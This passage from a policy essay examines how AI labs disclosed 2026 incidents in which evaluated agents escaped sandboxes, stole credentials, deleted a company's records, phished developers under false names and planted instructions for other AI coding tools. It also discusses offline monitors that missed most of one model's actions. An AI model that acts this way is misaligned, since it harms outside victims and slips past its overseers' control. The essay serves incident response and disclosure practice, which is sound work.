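- **July 19.** A third alert led to an investigation. Responders began stopping the evaluation about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and passwords.
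- **July 20.** OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved and told Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to its own intrusion, and the companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident.

One OpenAI team saw the message board in May, and the company's on-call responders identified it eight days before the July 5 incident. Yet OpenAI writes that in early July the board's existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for incident response. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, and said in August that it was still reviewing how its staff had handled them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* says more bluntly that the company "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

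This is why a disclosure should state who knew what between the first signal and recognition of the incident, by role if not by name. Readers can't tell from the date of the last alert whether staff noticed nothing, which calls for better monitoring, or noticed and carried on, which calls for clearer rules about who can stop a run and who must be told.

OpenAI's first statement had none of these dates. Right after describing the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", so a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had caught the attack. The July 19 alert actually concerned later activity in OpenAI's own network, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. The statement wasn't false, since its next paragraph credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the intrusion on its side, but two dates would have prevented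 the misunderstanding. More than a week later, the public still didn't know when OpenAI had realised its models were responsible, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

Even the date of the earliest event depends on what the lab chooses to count, and each of the dates below is defensible if the lab explains what it marks. The timeline in OpenAI's August blog post starts on May 12, with the first message on the board. The technical report's narrative starts on May 8, when an agent tried and failed to reach the internet, and its table of events starts on April 20, when an agent first wrote a file to the package store. The tables above use May 26 because that was when agents got out.

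### The case for publishing quickly

A quick announcement lets other labs check their own systems, as Anthropic did in July. If OpenAI had disclosed nothing until its full report, Anthropic would presumably have started checking about five weeks later and kept running the same misconfigured tests in the meantime. Axios reports that Meta also disclosed, in the weeks after the attack, that its models had hacked real systems during testing, but it doesn't report whether OpenAI's announcement prompted Meta to look.

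OpenAI's public warning did not prevent the AISI incident, however. AISI's agents began acting against real people on July 25, four days after OpenAI's announcement. AISI explains that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

OpenAI's wording may also have contributed, because it described models breaking out of a "highly isolated environment" through an unknown software flaw. A tester that had deliberately given its agents internet access might not have recognised its own situation in that description. A warning that agents under test may attack outsiders to finish a task, however they get online, would have applied directly to AISI. A fast statement is most useful when it describes the danger broadly enough for readers with different setups to recognise it.

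By late May, staff at OpenAI had seen that agents in supposedly closed tests were reaching the internet, which Anthropic later found so useful to know. A short notice in early June might have led Anthropic to find its April incidents a month and a half earlier. But a company can't publish what its leaders haven't understood, so the main problem in May and June was a failure to escalate. A publication deadline that starts when a company recognizes an incident would not have prevented that failure.

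### The case for waiting

Early accounts contain mistakes, and several of the summer's did.

Hugging Face wrote on July 16 that it didn't know which model the intruder had used, "whether a jailbroken hosted model or an unrestricted open-weight one". The model was neither, so Hugging Face would have been safer stopping at "we do not know". It published a longer report on July 27 and corrected it two days later to make clear that only a customer's application had been hacked, not Modal itself.

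OpenAI first described the model mainly responsible as a "pre-release model", which suggested that it planned to release the model to customers. On July 28 it corrected this, saying the model was a research prototype that it had never meant to release and had deactivated. According to its August report, staff found another version from the same model family and shut it down on July 29.

Outside investigators had the same trouble. METR's team at first thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages, was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On their third visit to OpenAI, in mid-August, they learned it was an agent's name.

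These errors were mostly minor. None would have misled another lab about whether to check its own tests. The confusion over Modal was the most harmful, because Modal's customers might have started replacing credentials for no reason, and Modal had to defend itself over a breach it hadn't suffered. Explaining why a model acted is riskier than stating what it did, and Anthropic had to withdraw some of its explanations.

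How much a lab gains by waiting depends on how much material it has to review. AISI had 122 runs, so in a week it could scan all of them with software, have experts analyse them by hand, and publish a full technical report with its first statement. Anthropic had more than a thousand times as many runs. METR needed three visits over two and a half weeks to study six days of activity, and OpenAI gave it a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. For incidents of that size, waiting for a complete account will delay publication by months.

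More time also wouldn't have fixed the biggest gap in OpenAI's first statement, which left out two events the company had on record more than two weeks before the announcement. Its responders had opened a security incident on July 5, and the company had reported a flaw to JFrog, the package store's maker, on July 6. The people who wrote the statement may not have connected these events with Hugging Face yet. But OpenAI had already established that they happened, and the case for waiting applies to facts a lab hasn't established.

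A week from recognising an incident seems a reasonable limit for a lab's first statement. All four organisations met it, including Anthropic, which published after six days even though three had passed before it contacted the companies its models had attacked. A lab may need longer if a victim has not yet been warned or if publication would expose an unfixed flaw. Otherwise, a lab that takes a month should explain why.

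### How three incidents became four

On July 30, Anthropic wrote that it had reviewed 141,006 runs "where Claude could have obtained internet access" and found three incidents. That wording suggests that the review covered every such run.

In September, Anthropic described the same 141,006 as the transcripts in which it had *believed* Claude could have obtained access. It had relied on AI agents for the search because of the volume and because it wanted to publish quickly, and the agents had missed a set of transcripts. Staff found these in August while gathering files for METR. The set contained a fourth incident, which moved Anthropic's earliest known event from April back to January.

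The wider search covered 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as the earlier search. It added training environments, many evaluations unrelated to hacking, and the logs of subagents (helper agents that a model starts to do part of its work). It found all four known incidents again and nothing else as serious.

Checking whether a search finds the known cases again is a sensible test, but a weak one with only four cases. A search that caught only half of all such incidents would still catch all four about 6% of the time. Anthropic designed this search after it had seen the four, so it may be better at finding incidents like them than other kinds. A lab could run a stronger test by planting made-up incidents of several kinds among the transcripts and publishing what share the search found.

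The correction was also slower than the original disclosure. Anthropic published the first three incidents six days after finding them. It found the fourth in August and announced it on September 9, at least nine days later. On August 31, it had published an update on its safety work that mentioned the three incidents from July. By September 9 it had notified everyone affected, which may account for some of the delay. The public learned of the January incident more than seven months after it happened.

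### What OpenAI left outside its report

OpenAI corrected its account of the incident's scope in stages. The July 28 update added the four accounts on other services and mentioned "a few accounts accessed as part of other evaluations" without describing them. The August report added the warnings from May, June and early July.

On September 4, Reuters reported another case. Researchers including Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, had searched the web in late August for traces of unauthorised agents. They found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a publicly editable German-language site for programmers. The agents had used the site as a message board to share test answers.

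*OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters story. A spokesperson told Reuters that a report on the Hugging Face incident wouldn't have included this activity because the two were unrelated.

This is a partly fair description of the report's scope, but OpenAI also included activity that it considered separate from the attack, such as the July 19 intrusion into its own network and some use of Hugging Face accounts in May. More importantly, readers of the August report could not have known that OpenAI was leaving out a similar case. One sentence saying that it knew of other incidents and would report them separately would have been enough.

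Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI then told Reuters that he had counted 18 more undisclosed sites that the agents used between May and July. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers were still finding more.

OpenAI had written on July 28 that it had found no other activity "at the level of severity or scale" of the Hugging Face attack. That may still be true, since posting on an open wiki is much less serious than breaking into a company's servers. But a statement like that only sets an upper limit, and readers can't tell from it how much activity the lab has found below that limit.

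### What makes a first statement correctable

A lab that publishes within a week will get some things wrong. It can prepare for this in the first statement.

A disclosure should start by stating which records the lab searched, what dates they covered, how staff chose them, whether people or software read them, and what was left out. Anthropic gave an exact number of runs in July but didn't explain how it had put the set together, so outsiders had no basis for suspecting that one was missing. A lab should also list any related incidents it knows about but is excluding.

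The statement should name specific things the lab doesn't know. Calling the findings "preliminary", as OpenAI did, tells readers that something may change but not what. Hugging Face and AISI told readers which questions were still open. Hugging Face wrote that it was still assessing whether the intruder had reached customer data, and AISI wrote that it couldn't yet be certain when its agent understood that it was acting in the real world.

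None of the four gave a date for its next full account. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had promised a technical report but given no timeline, and the company later said only "in the coming weeks". Anthropic did set one deadline, promising on July 30 to release a redacted transcript of the malicious-package incident within a week. Its September report presents the transcript as a new release, which suggests the company missed that deadline. Even a missed deadline gives outsiders something definite to ask about. A lab that isn't ready in time can publish a short note explaining the delay, much as aviation investigators must do on each anniversary of an accident.

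Finally, the lab needs a visible log of changes. OpenAI's page is the best example from the summer. The company put dated updates above the original text and left that text in place, so anyone can compare the two. But "pre-release model" still appears in the original paragraph with no note beside it to warn readers who skip the updates. Hugging Face made its change about Modal "quietly", in Forlini's word, so people who had read the first version had no reason to look again. Anthropic added a dated note to its July statement to fix the name of an evaluation, but made its much larger corrections in a separate document six weeks later. Corrections of that size belong in both places, because many people will find the older page first.

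Each entry in the log should give the old claim, the new one, the date and how the lab found the error. Anthropic's entry would record that its count rose from three incidents to four on September 9, because the first search had missed a set of transcripts that staff found while preparing files for METR. Each entry should also state whether the lab has just learned the new fact or had known it and not published it. For example, Anthropic first learned of the January incident in August, while OpenAI's responders had known about the June 27 alert since that day.

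## Who must be told before the public, and what do they need?

Before a lab publishes anything, it should contact the people who can still limit the damage. If an agent has stolen a company's credentials, for example, the company needs to change them before an announcement draws other attackers' attention to the break-in. The table lists these parties in the order they usually need to be told.

| Party | What it can do | What it needs from the lab |
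|---|---|---|
| People whose systems or accounts the agent entered | Shut the agent out, restore data, warn their own users | Systems and times; credentials to change; data the agent read, copied, altered or deleted; where copies went; addresses and file names to search for in logs; a technical contact |
| Platforms that carried the activity, such as GitHub or PyPI | Remove what the agent left, preserve records, reach users | Accounts, packages and files the agent created, with dates |
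| Evaluation partners | Stop similar tests for other clients, check their own logs | The faulty setting; the runs it affected; the transcripts |
| Other labs running the same set-up | Pause tests, search their own transcripts | How the failure happened; what to search for |
| Authorities | Investigate, warn others | Whose model was responsible; known victims; whether the activity has stopped; a legal contact |

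The order changes if the agent's work is still online. For example, if people can still download a malicious package, the lab should tell the hosting platform first, because it can take the package down. Legal deadlines may also require the lab to tell the authorities sooner.

The first message can be incomplete, but it should include any damage the lab already knows about. The company whose records Claude deleted, for example, needed to know quickly, because many businesses overwrite old backups after a few weeks. Anthropic's July statement didn't mention the deletion, so the company could have learned of it only from a private notice or its own investigation.

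### Three notification sequences

Hugging Face had to warn people without knowing who had attacked it. In its July 16 statement, it promised to contact affected parties directly. When OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face the next day, neither company knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

They made the connection on July 20, when they compared stolen credentials and found that two matched. The match alone proved little, because different attackers can steal the same credential. But according to OpenAI, Hugging Face's evidence also contained the network name of OpenAI's package store and the outside account where OpenAI's agents had stored files.

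OpenAI doesn't say when Hugging Face found the network name. If the companies had compared suspicious addresses on July 17, OpenAI might have stopped its tests before July 19, when agents broke into OpenAI's research cluster. When a lab that tests hacking agents reads about an attack by an unknown AI agent, it should first check whether the agent was its own.

The authorities also didn't know that the attack came from a lab's test. Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agent compromised a customer at a second tech firm* (2026) notes that the FBI had been alerted well before OpenAI noticed anything wrong. Investigators looking for an unknown attacker need to be told the source promptly, but OpenAI's July 21 post doesn't mention telling them.

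Anthropic identified its three incidents by Friday, July 24, but didn't notify Irregular and the three organisations until Monday, July 27. When it published on July 30, it had reached only two of the three organisations, neither of which had noticed the intrusion.

A weekend is a short delay after intrusions that went back to April, but any stolen credentials that still worked could be used until somebody changed them. Anthropic may have needed the time to confirm who owned the systems. It had less reason to make Irregular wait, because it had stopped its own cyber evaluations on July 23 and an evaluation company may be running a similar environment for another client.

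Publishing before reaching the third organisation was defensible because Anthropic had been trying to contact it for three days and didn't name it, and other labs needed the warning. But Anthropic gave no contact address for companies that might be affected, and described the third organisation only as the owner of an internet-facing application. Approximate dates and a contact address would have given that company a chance to recognise itself and get in touch. A lab that can't reach an affected organisation can also ask a national cyber response team to pass on a message.

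AISI had a different problem, because its agents had contacted individuals under false names. Before publishing on August 4, AISI told GitHub what the agents had done. The two organisations removed what the agents had left on the site and notified the users the agents had interacted with. AISI also contacted other affected parties.

Working through GitHub helped because GitHub can reach users whom AISI knows only by username, and its notices are easier to believe. A software maintainer who has just received messages from several invented people has good reason to distrust an email from a stranger claiming to represent a British government institute.

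The clean-up was urgent because later agents had already found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind. But deleting such material destroys evidence, so the lab or platform should keep a copy. OpenAI preserved the files its agents had stored in the outside account before removing them from public view.

Some labs may still have nobody clearly in charge of deciding whom to notify. In its August report, OpenAI promises to settle who decides on "affected-party notifications where appropriate", but it sets no deadline for sending them. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach recommends that whoever is responsible for an incident have "a tested way to contact an affected third party". That is worth arranging before a test starts, at least for the platforms an agent is most likely to reach.

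### Should a lab name the victims?

OpenAI's August report names Hugging Face and Modal but calls another company "Organization 1". Organization 1 runs a platform for storing software. Agents found a user's login for the platform on the public web and used the account from July 9 to July 13 to store credentials and attack tools. OpenAI found no evidence of any effect on Organization 1 beyond that account.

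Modal's experience is a good argument for anonymity. In its technical timeline, Hugging Face wrote that the agents had operated from a sandbox on the infrastructure of a provider it did not name. Reuters identified the provider as Modal within about a day. Akshat Bubna, Modal's chief technology officer, then had to explain that the agents had entered only an application that a customer had left open to anyone on the internet. *OpenAI’s rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms* (Stanciuc, 2026) described a compromised account at Modal, but people who read only the headline would think the agent had broken into the company itself.

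Anonymity also protects victims with weak defences. Claude got into real companies through weak passwords and pages that required no login. Naming those companies before they had fixed everything would have shown other attackers which ones to target. Victims may be more willing to share evidence with a lab that won't publicise their mistakes.

But leaving a victim unnamed can put other companies under suspicion. Anthropic reported that Claude had broken into a security company, which it didn't name. The next day StepSecurity, a firm in the same business, announced that it was not the victim. Sharma (2026) adds in *Anthropic Incident* that Anthropic had confirmed this in writing. A lab should give such confirmations when companies ask. But the real victim can't get one, and each one that becomes public narrows the list of companies it could be.

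The academics behind the hacking tests also had to answer questions. The application that the agents had taken over on Modal was associated with CyberGym, an earlier benchmark by the team behind ExploitGym. Jingxuan He, who helped create CyberGym, told Bloomberg he didn't know who had put the application there (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). According to Dubach, Hugging Face clarified on July 30 that an unknown third party had set it up and that ExploitGym's maintainers had no part in OpenAI's test.

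Keeping victims anonymous also makes the lab's account harder to check. Reporters could ask Modal what had happened, and OpenAI could quote Modal's answer in its report. For Organization 1, readers have only OpenAI's word that the damage stopped at one account. Likewise, nobody could ask Anthropic's victims whether the lab's July statement was complete. If the company whose records Claude deleted had been publicly known, a reporter might have learned of the deletion well before September.

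On balance, the victim should usually decide whether the lab names it. An exception is a platform whose users may need to act. For example, one of OpenAI's agents added a new item to an existing software collection on Organization 1's platform. OpenAI later began removing the agents' public material there, but anyone who had downloaded that item would need to know which platform and collection to check. A lab that names a platform for this reason should say in the same sentence what the agent did not reach.

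When a victim stays anonymous, a lab can still let an independent investigator check the facts by sharing the victim's name, so that the investigator can contact the victim directly. In July Anthropic was discussing a review in which METR would see all the transcripts, including those Anthropic was withholding from the public to protect the victims. A lab can also state whether the victim has read the published description and disputes any of it.

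### When the victim praises the lab

OpenAI titled its July 21 announcement *OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation*. Someone who read only the title might not realise that OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. In the post, OpenAI announced that it had brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme, which lets security teams use its models' cyber abilities for defence. The post closes with a statement from Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, who was "grateful for the collaboration with OpenAI".

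Hugging Face had reasons to be polite about OpenAI in public, because it was accepting the lab's help and OpenAI was its customer. Nothing published suggests that it traded praise for access, and it had a practical reason to want better tools. When it first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

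The timing of Delangue's statement matters more than the motive, because the companies had linked their investigations only the day before, leaving Delangue hardly any time to check OpenAI's account. Delangue didn't vouch for that account either, but thanked OpenAI and argued that no company could solve AI safety by "working in secret", which is close to a criticism. The quote is good evidence that the two companies were cooperating, but it does not show that OpenAI's account was accurate or complete.

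It could easily look like more than that. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) ran Delangue's praise under the label "The other side", although OpenAI's own post contained the same words. A lab that quotes a victim should state what it has given or promised the victim, and which facts the victim has confirmed. It should never make its help conditional on the victim's approval or silence.

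Hugging Face's separate technical account was much more useful. Fortune contrasted its 23 pages with the seven bullet points OpenAI published alongside it. According to the summary Schneier reproduces, Hugging Face had recovered some of the agents' logs from the sandbox they used as a base and matched them with its server records. Much of its evidence therefore didn't depend on OpenAI. The account also revealed that the agents had used someone else's sandbox, which OpenAI hadn't mentioned on July 21.

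Outsiders can compare two accounts and look for differences. According to Dubach, Hugging Face dates the agents' first command with full control of the outside sandbox to 04:01 UTC on July 9. OpenAI's table of events lists the first confirmed access of that kind at 11:34, seven and a half hours later. The gap may exist because the companies worked from different logs, and it doesn't change the overall story. But someone who read only one account would have no reason to think the time was uncertain.

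Other researchers could also build on the victim's account. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* supplements the timeline by analysing more than 500 files the agents left in public repositories. Elastic, a security software company, matched each stage of the attack to rules its customers can use to detect similar behaviour.

A victim's account isn't neutral either. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline, and Hugging Face had its own reputation to protect. Its figure of five customer datasets may be accurate, but as Dubach points out, readers can easily mistake it for the full extent of the intrusion, when the agents had also reached an internal database and a file of 136 keys.

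Few victims could produce a timeline like Hugging Face's. A small company with weak passwords probably has no forensic team and may not keep detailed logs. The lab should give such a victim the relevant parts of the transcripts and offer to pay for an investigator the victim chooses. The victim should be free to publish what the investigator finds.

### People the lab can't identify

Some affected people can't receive a private notice because nobody knows who they are. Of the 15 systems that ran Claude's malicious package, Anthropic identified the one belonging to the security company, but it didn't say in its July statement whether it had traced the owners of the other 14. Anthropic gave PyPI's staff information to help them search for related activity. But PyPI lets people download packages without an account, so its staff couldn't write to everyone who had installed this one.

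For these people, the public disclosure is also the notice. It needs to include:

- the exact name and version of the package
- the date and hours when it was available, with the time zone
- how to check whether a machine installed it
- what the code collected, and which passwords or keys to change
- what the lab has done with any data it received
- a contact for people who find the package on their systems

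Anthropic's July 30 statement gave the number of systems and roughly how long the package was online, but not the package's name or the date. Somebody who had installed an unfamiliar package that spring couldn't tell from the statement whether it was Claude's. Corgea, a security vendor, named a package itself and published advice for people who had installed it. If Corgea named the wrong package, people who had installed Claude's could have checked their machines, found nothing and left their stolen keys in use.

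One possible reason to withhold the package's name is that it might have led readers to the victim, since security companies often publish alerts about malicious packages. But Anthropic was already working with that company and could have warned it before publishing. The owners of the other systems had no such help, and some may have had working credentials in a collection that Claude had set up.

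Hugging Face's July 16 notice handled a similar problem better. The company didn't yet know whose data the intruder had reached, so it asked all its users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity, and gave a security address for anyone who thought they were affected. Many users probably replaced tokens unnecessarily, but that takes only a few minutes. Such broad advice would make less sense if companies had to rebuild their servers to follow it.

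The users whose tokens OpenAI's agents had used are easier to find. Besides the 14 Hugging Face tokens from July, agents had found six others in May. OpenAI wrote on July 28 that it would keep notifying the owners of affected services. Notifying the service can work for tokens, because Hugging Face issued them and can trace the accounts. The lab still has to ask the service to warn the users, since they may not know their tokens are on the public web.

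AISI's incident may have affected people who never saw a message from an agent. One agent planted instructions where it expected other people's AI coding tools to read and follow them. GitHub could notify the users the agent had contacted, but not necessarily everyone whose tool had read the instructions. AISI's blog post offers general security advice, such as being careful with outside code. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* notes that AISI didn't identify the targeted project. AISI found no resulting harm, which makes this omission less serious than Anthropic's, but developers who had let an AI tool work on that project in late July had no way to know they should check what it had done.

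## How much technical detail should be published?

Publishing the name of Claude's malicious package would have helped people who had installed it and given attackers almost nothing they could use. Most details of an AI incident are harder to judge. An explanation of how an agent escaped a sandbox shows other labs what to fix, but it also shows attackers what to try against anyone who hasn't fixed it yet. Software security researchers have argued about this problem for decades, and their usual answer depends on whether a fix exists.

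### Deadlines for disclosing a flaw

In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes the details once a fix exists or a deadline passes. Without a deadline, some makers would leave a flaw unfixed for years.

CERT/CC, a coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, normally publishes a software flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the maker has a fix. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days. If the maker releases a fix in time, Project Zero publishes the technical details 30 days later, so that users have time to install the fix. The deadline is seven days instead of 90 if attackers are already using the flaw. In July 2025 Project Zero also began announcing, within a week of each report, which product has a flaw and when the deadline expires, without describing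 the flaw.

These rules don't fit AI incidents well, because the lab's own agents have often used the flaw before the lab reports it. The seven-day deadline seems the closest match. The flaw is still urgent after the lab stops the agents, since they may have left attack tools where other people can find them. OpenAI's agents kept some of their tools in a public account on Organization 1's platform.

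### Does publishing help attackers more than defenders?

*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and colleagues, is the best-known evidence on how disclosure affects the speed of fixes. It uses records of flaws from the early 2000s, taken from CERT/CC and the public database SecurityFocus, to compare how quickly software makers released fixes before and after a flaw became public. At any given moment, a maker that hadn't yet fixed a flaw was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a fix if the flaw was public.

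In *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (2006), Arora, Nandkumar and Telang studied attacks on honeypots, decoy machines that attract intruders. When a software maker fixed a secret flaw, attacks on it jumped and then gradually declined. When the flaw was already public, a fix reduced attacks. The jump probably happened because attackers could find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the software. Releasing a fix is therefore a kind of disclosure, even if the maker says nothing about the flaw.

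These data are more than twenty years old, and attackers have become much faster. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated in *How Low Can You Go?* (2024) that the average time from a fix to the first known attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. Most of that fall came before AI models were good at hacking, so AI can't be the whole explanation. But AI has clearly increased the number of flaws being published. Epoch AI counted around 2,500 high- and critical-severity flaws that notable organisations published in July 2026, about five times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April.

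If attackers can work out a flaw from its fix within days, hiding the details for another month protects users less than it used to. The delay still has some value, because many attackers lack the skill or the models to do this. But a customer with hundreds of fixes to install needs to know which ones are urgent.

Secrecy can also fail before the planned date. On September 23, 2024, Simone Margaritelli announced that he had privately reported a severe flaw affecting almost all versions of Linux and would publish the details on September 30. He then suspected a leak and published four days early, revealing that the problem lay in CUPS, a printing system. JFrog's *Unix CUPS Unauthenticated RCE Zero Day Vulnerabilities* (2024) notes that the early publication included a full demonstration of the attack. Today a rumour about where to look may be enough for an attacker to find a flaw by having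 a model search the product.

This makes it riskier to name a product before a fix exists. Project Zero can do so fairly safely, because people already assume that a large product such as Windows has undiscovered flaws. A lab that names a product and adds that an agent used it to escape onto the internet reveals much more. The lab should wait for the fix, but have a short warning and temporary protective advice ready in case of a leak.

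### The flaws in Artifactory

OpenAI privately reported a flaw in Artifactory to JFrog on July 6, after agents had used it to gain administrator rights. On July 21, when OpenAI announced its models' part in the Hugging Face attack, it described the flaw only as a zero-day in third-party software that it hosted internally, as Axios reported. OpenAI was right not to name Artifactory, because many companies run their own copies and would have had no fix to install.

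JFrog revealed the product's name on July 27 in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026), a blog post announcing that fixes were available to all customers. Hugging Face published its technical timeline the same day and still called the product a "package registry cache proxy" in the summary that Schneier reproduces. Paganini's *OpenAI AI Model Used JFrog Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI soon named it too.

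Also on July 27, JFrog published 13 Artifactory entries in the CVE system, which gives each publicly known software flaw a number. The entries list the vulnerable and fixed versions but don't mention that anyone had exploited the flaws. JFrog can issue CVE numbers for its own products, so no outsider had to approve the wording.

Dan Goodin of Ars Technica, in a report reposted by Fast Feed, wrote that JFrog declined to give details customers needed to assess their risk, such as the conditions under which an attacker could exploit the flaws. Outsiders tried to work out which flaws the agents had used by checking who had reported them. Goodin found three that an OpenAI researcher had reported. *Before the Hugging Face Breach* also names three, only two of which are on Goodin's list, and Willison (2026) counted eight in JFrog's release notes. Even a complete and accurate list wouldn't have shown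 which flaws the agents used, because OpenAI's staff could have reported others.

JFrog had good reason to withhold attack instructions while customers were updating, but much less reason to hide which flaws the agents had exploited. Between July 27 and August 28 it published 43 Artifactory entries, compared with eight in all of 2024, so its customers needed to know where to start.

Customers may also have missed earlier chances to protect themselves. Four of the 13 entries from July 27 list an older first fixed version than the other nine, which suggests that JFrog had already fixed these flaws without announcing them. The flaw that OpenAI reported on July 6 appears to be one of the four. Its entry came out 21 days after the report, well within CERT/CC's 45 days but three times Project Zero's limit for a flaw under attack. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added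 another of the four to its catalogue of exploited flaws on September 11, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026).

In an August 5 update, JFrog praised the speed of the private collaboration, writing that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. The collaboration does seem to have been fast, but agents got out again on July 8 through other flaws, so the system was patched only against the flaws the two companies knew about.

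The two long accounts of the attack contain far more detail than JFrog's entries. Willison wrote that Hugging Face's timeline "doubles as a crash-course in modern adversarial security approaches", which is praise but also a reason for caution. Hugging Face could safely publish so much because the flaws it described at length were in its own service. It had fixed them by July 16, and its customers did not need to install anything.

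In its August 26 report, OpenAI explains how several flaws in Artifactory worked. Artifactory is another company's product, and many companies still had to update it. One flaw appears to match an entry from July 27, so customers would have had 30 days to install the fix, the same period Project Zero allows. Another, CVE-2026-66384, had been public for only 14 days. OpenAI writes that the agents' use of that flaw played no part in the Hugging Face attack, so a general description would have been enough until mid-September.

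Paganini (2026) reported in *U.S. CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws* that CISA had added CVE-2026-66384 to its catalogue by August 28 and given federal agencies until September 10 to fix it. SecurityWeek knew of no attacks using it apart from those by OpenAI's agents, according to a report reposted in Rankiteo's *JFrog*. The early publication therefore seems to have done no harm in its first days.

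Even with all this detail, The Stack reported that the agents had used CVE-2026-66384 to escape their sandbox, when according to OpenAI they used it to tamper with software stored inside OpenAI's network. A short table would have prevented the mistake and helped customers more than several pages of narrative. For each flaw, it should give the CVE number, what the agents gained from it, the dates they used it and the version that fixes it.

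The Stack's main story was about a different flaw, which JFrog fixed on August 28. Four days later, on September 1, the security firm watchTowr began seeing attackers use it on decoy systems. OpenAI's report doesn't mention this flaw, and JFrog didn't say who found it, so there is no basis for blaming OpenAI's disclosure for the attacks. But four days is very little time for a company that runs its own copy of the software to install a fix, especially if it has to test the update first.

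### Who gains from each kind of detail?

A lab has to decide about more than software flaws, so the table covers the main kinds of detail in an AI incident. "Vetted readers" are outside investigators and researchers who agree to keep the material confidential.

| Detail | Who gains | When to publish | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators of compromise | Defenders | At once, without working passwords or links to stolen data | Defenders can search their own logs |
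| Patched flaws | Defenders, and attackers who target slow updaters | CVE number, effect and fixed version at once; full explanation about 30 days after the fix | Customers need time to update |
| Unpatched flaws | Mostly attackers | After a fix, or when the deadline passes | Nobody can install a fix yet |
| Task prompts | Other labs and researchers | Wording about limits at once; the rest to vetted readers while the test is in use | Readers need to know what the agent was told; test answers would spoil the test |
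| Safeguard settings | The public and other labs | Which were on or off, at once; exact filter rules never | Customers need to know whether their version had the same protections |
| Raw transcripts | Researchers, but also rivals and attackers | Redacted, after fixes; complete to vetted readers | They contain both the best evidence and victims' data |
| Chain of thought | Researchers and rivals | With the transcript, in continuous passages | Short quotations can mislead |
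| Weaknesses in monitoring | Other labs, but possibly later models too | Failure rates at once; general cause after a fix; exact rules to vetted readers only | Labs can test their own monitors for the same problem |

If an agent escaped through an unpatched flaw, the lab can still warn people on the first day that agents may get out through software that connects a sandbox to the internet. Other labs can act on that warning without knowing which product has the flaw. Securities law similarly lets listed companies withhold technical detail that would impede their response to an incident.

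Labs can usually publish safeguard settings with little risk. In July, Anthropic listed which protections had been off and said the models were not the "helpful-only" versions, without safety training, that it sometimes tests. Attackers learn almost nothing from this, because customers can't switch those protections off. Other labs learn that safety training alone didn't stop the models.

Publishing details about monitoring is more delicate. Anthropic reported in September that one of its offline monitors, which review transcripts after the fact, would have flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during its attack but only around 1% of Mythos 5's. Anthropic published this result and the general reason for it before it had finished improving the monitor, and ran an additional monitor in the meantime.

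That was a reasonable risk. The monitor watches Anthropic's internal use of its models, so an outside criminal has few ways to exploit the weakness. A future Claude model might exploit it after learning about it from public text in its training data. Anthropic could have reduced this risk by publishing only the 1% figure until the improvement was ready, and other labs would still have known to check their own monitors.

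### The spying report without indicators

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out most of a spying campaign against about 30 organisations. The report included no indicators of compromise, which are traces of an intruder, such as internet addresses and file names, that defenders can look for on their own systems. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised this omission, and others in the field objected that defenders could neither check the story nor act on it.

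Anthropic wrote in the report that it had notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities, who may have received indicators privately. This is a partial answer, because it covers the victims Anthropic knew about but not any the group had reached by other means. A better defence would be that the spies were still at large and would have abandoned any address or tool that Anthropic published.

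When the intruder is the lab's own agent and the lab has stopped it, the lab can't justify withholding the agent's traces on the grounds that publishing them would warn the intruder. The main danger is that a trace leads readers to something harmful, such as a public dataset where the agent put stolen passwords, so the lab has to get such material taken down before publishing the trace.

Hugging Face also listed no indicators in its July 16 notice, though it said it had extracted some. It had a better excuse than OpenAI or Anthropic would have had that month, because it still believed it was dealing with an unknown attacker.

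Descriptions of an attacker's behaviour stay useful longer than indicators such as addresses, which can go out of date quickly. Hugging Face described an intruder using many short-lived sandboxes, whose addresses would soon have been useless to search for. Elastic could match its detection rules to the attack because the timeline described what the agents did at each stage.

### Transcripts

Transcripts are the hardest case because the same transcript can help researchers and endanger victims. With its September assessment, Anthropic released one lightly redacted transcript, from the run in which Mythos 5 published the malicious package. It withheld the others to protect the victims.

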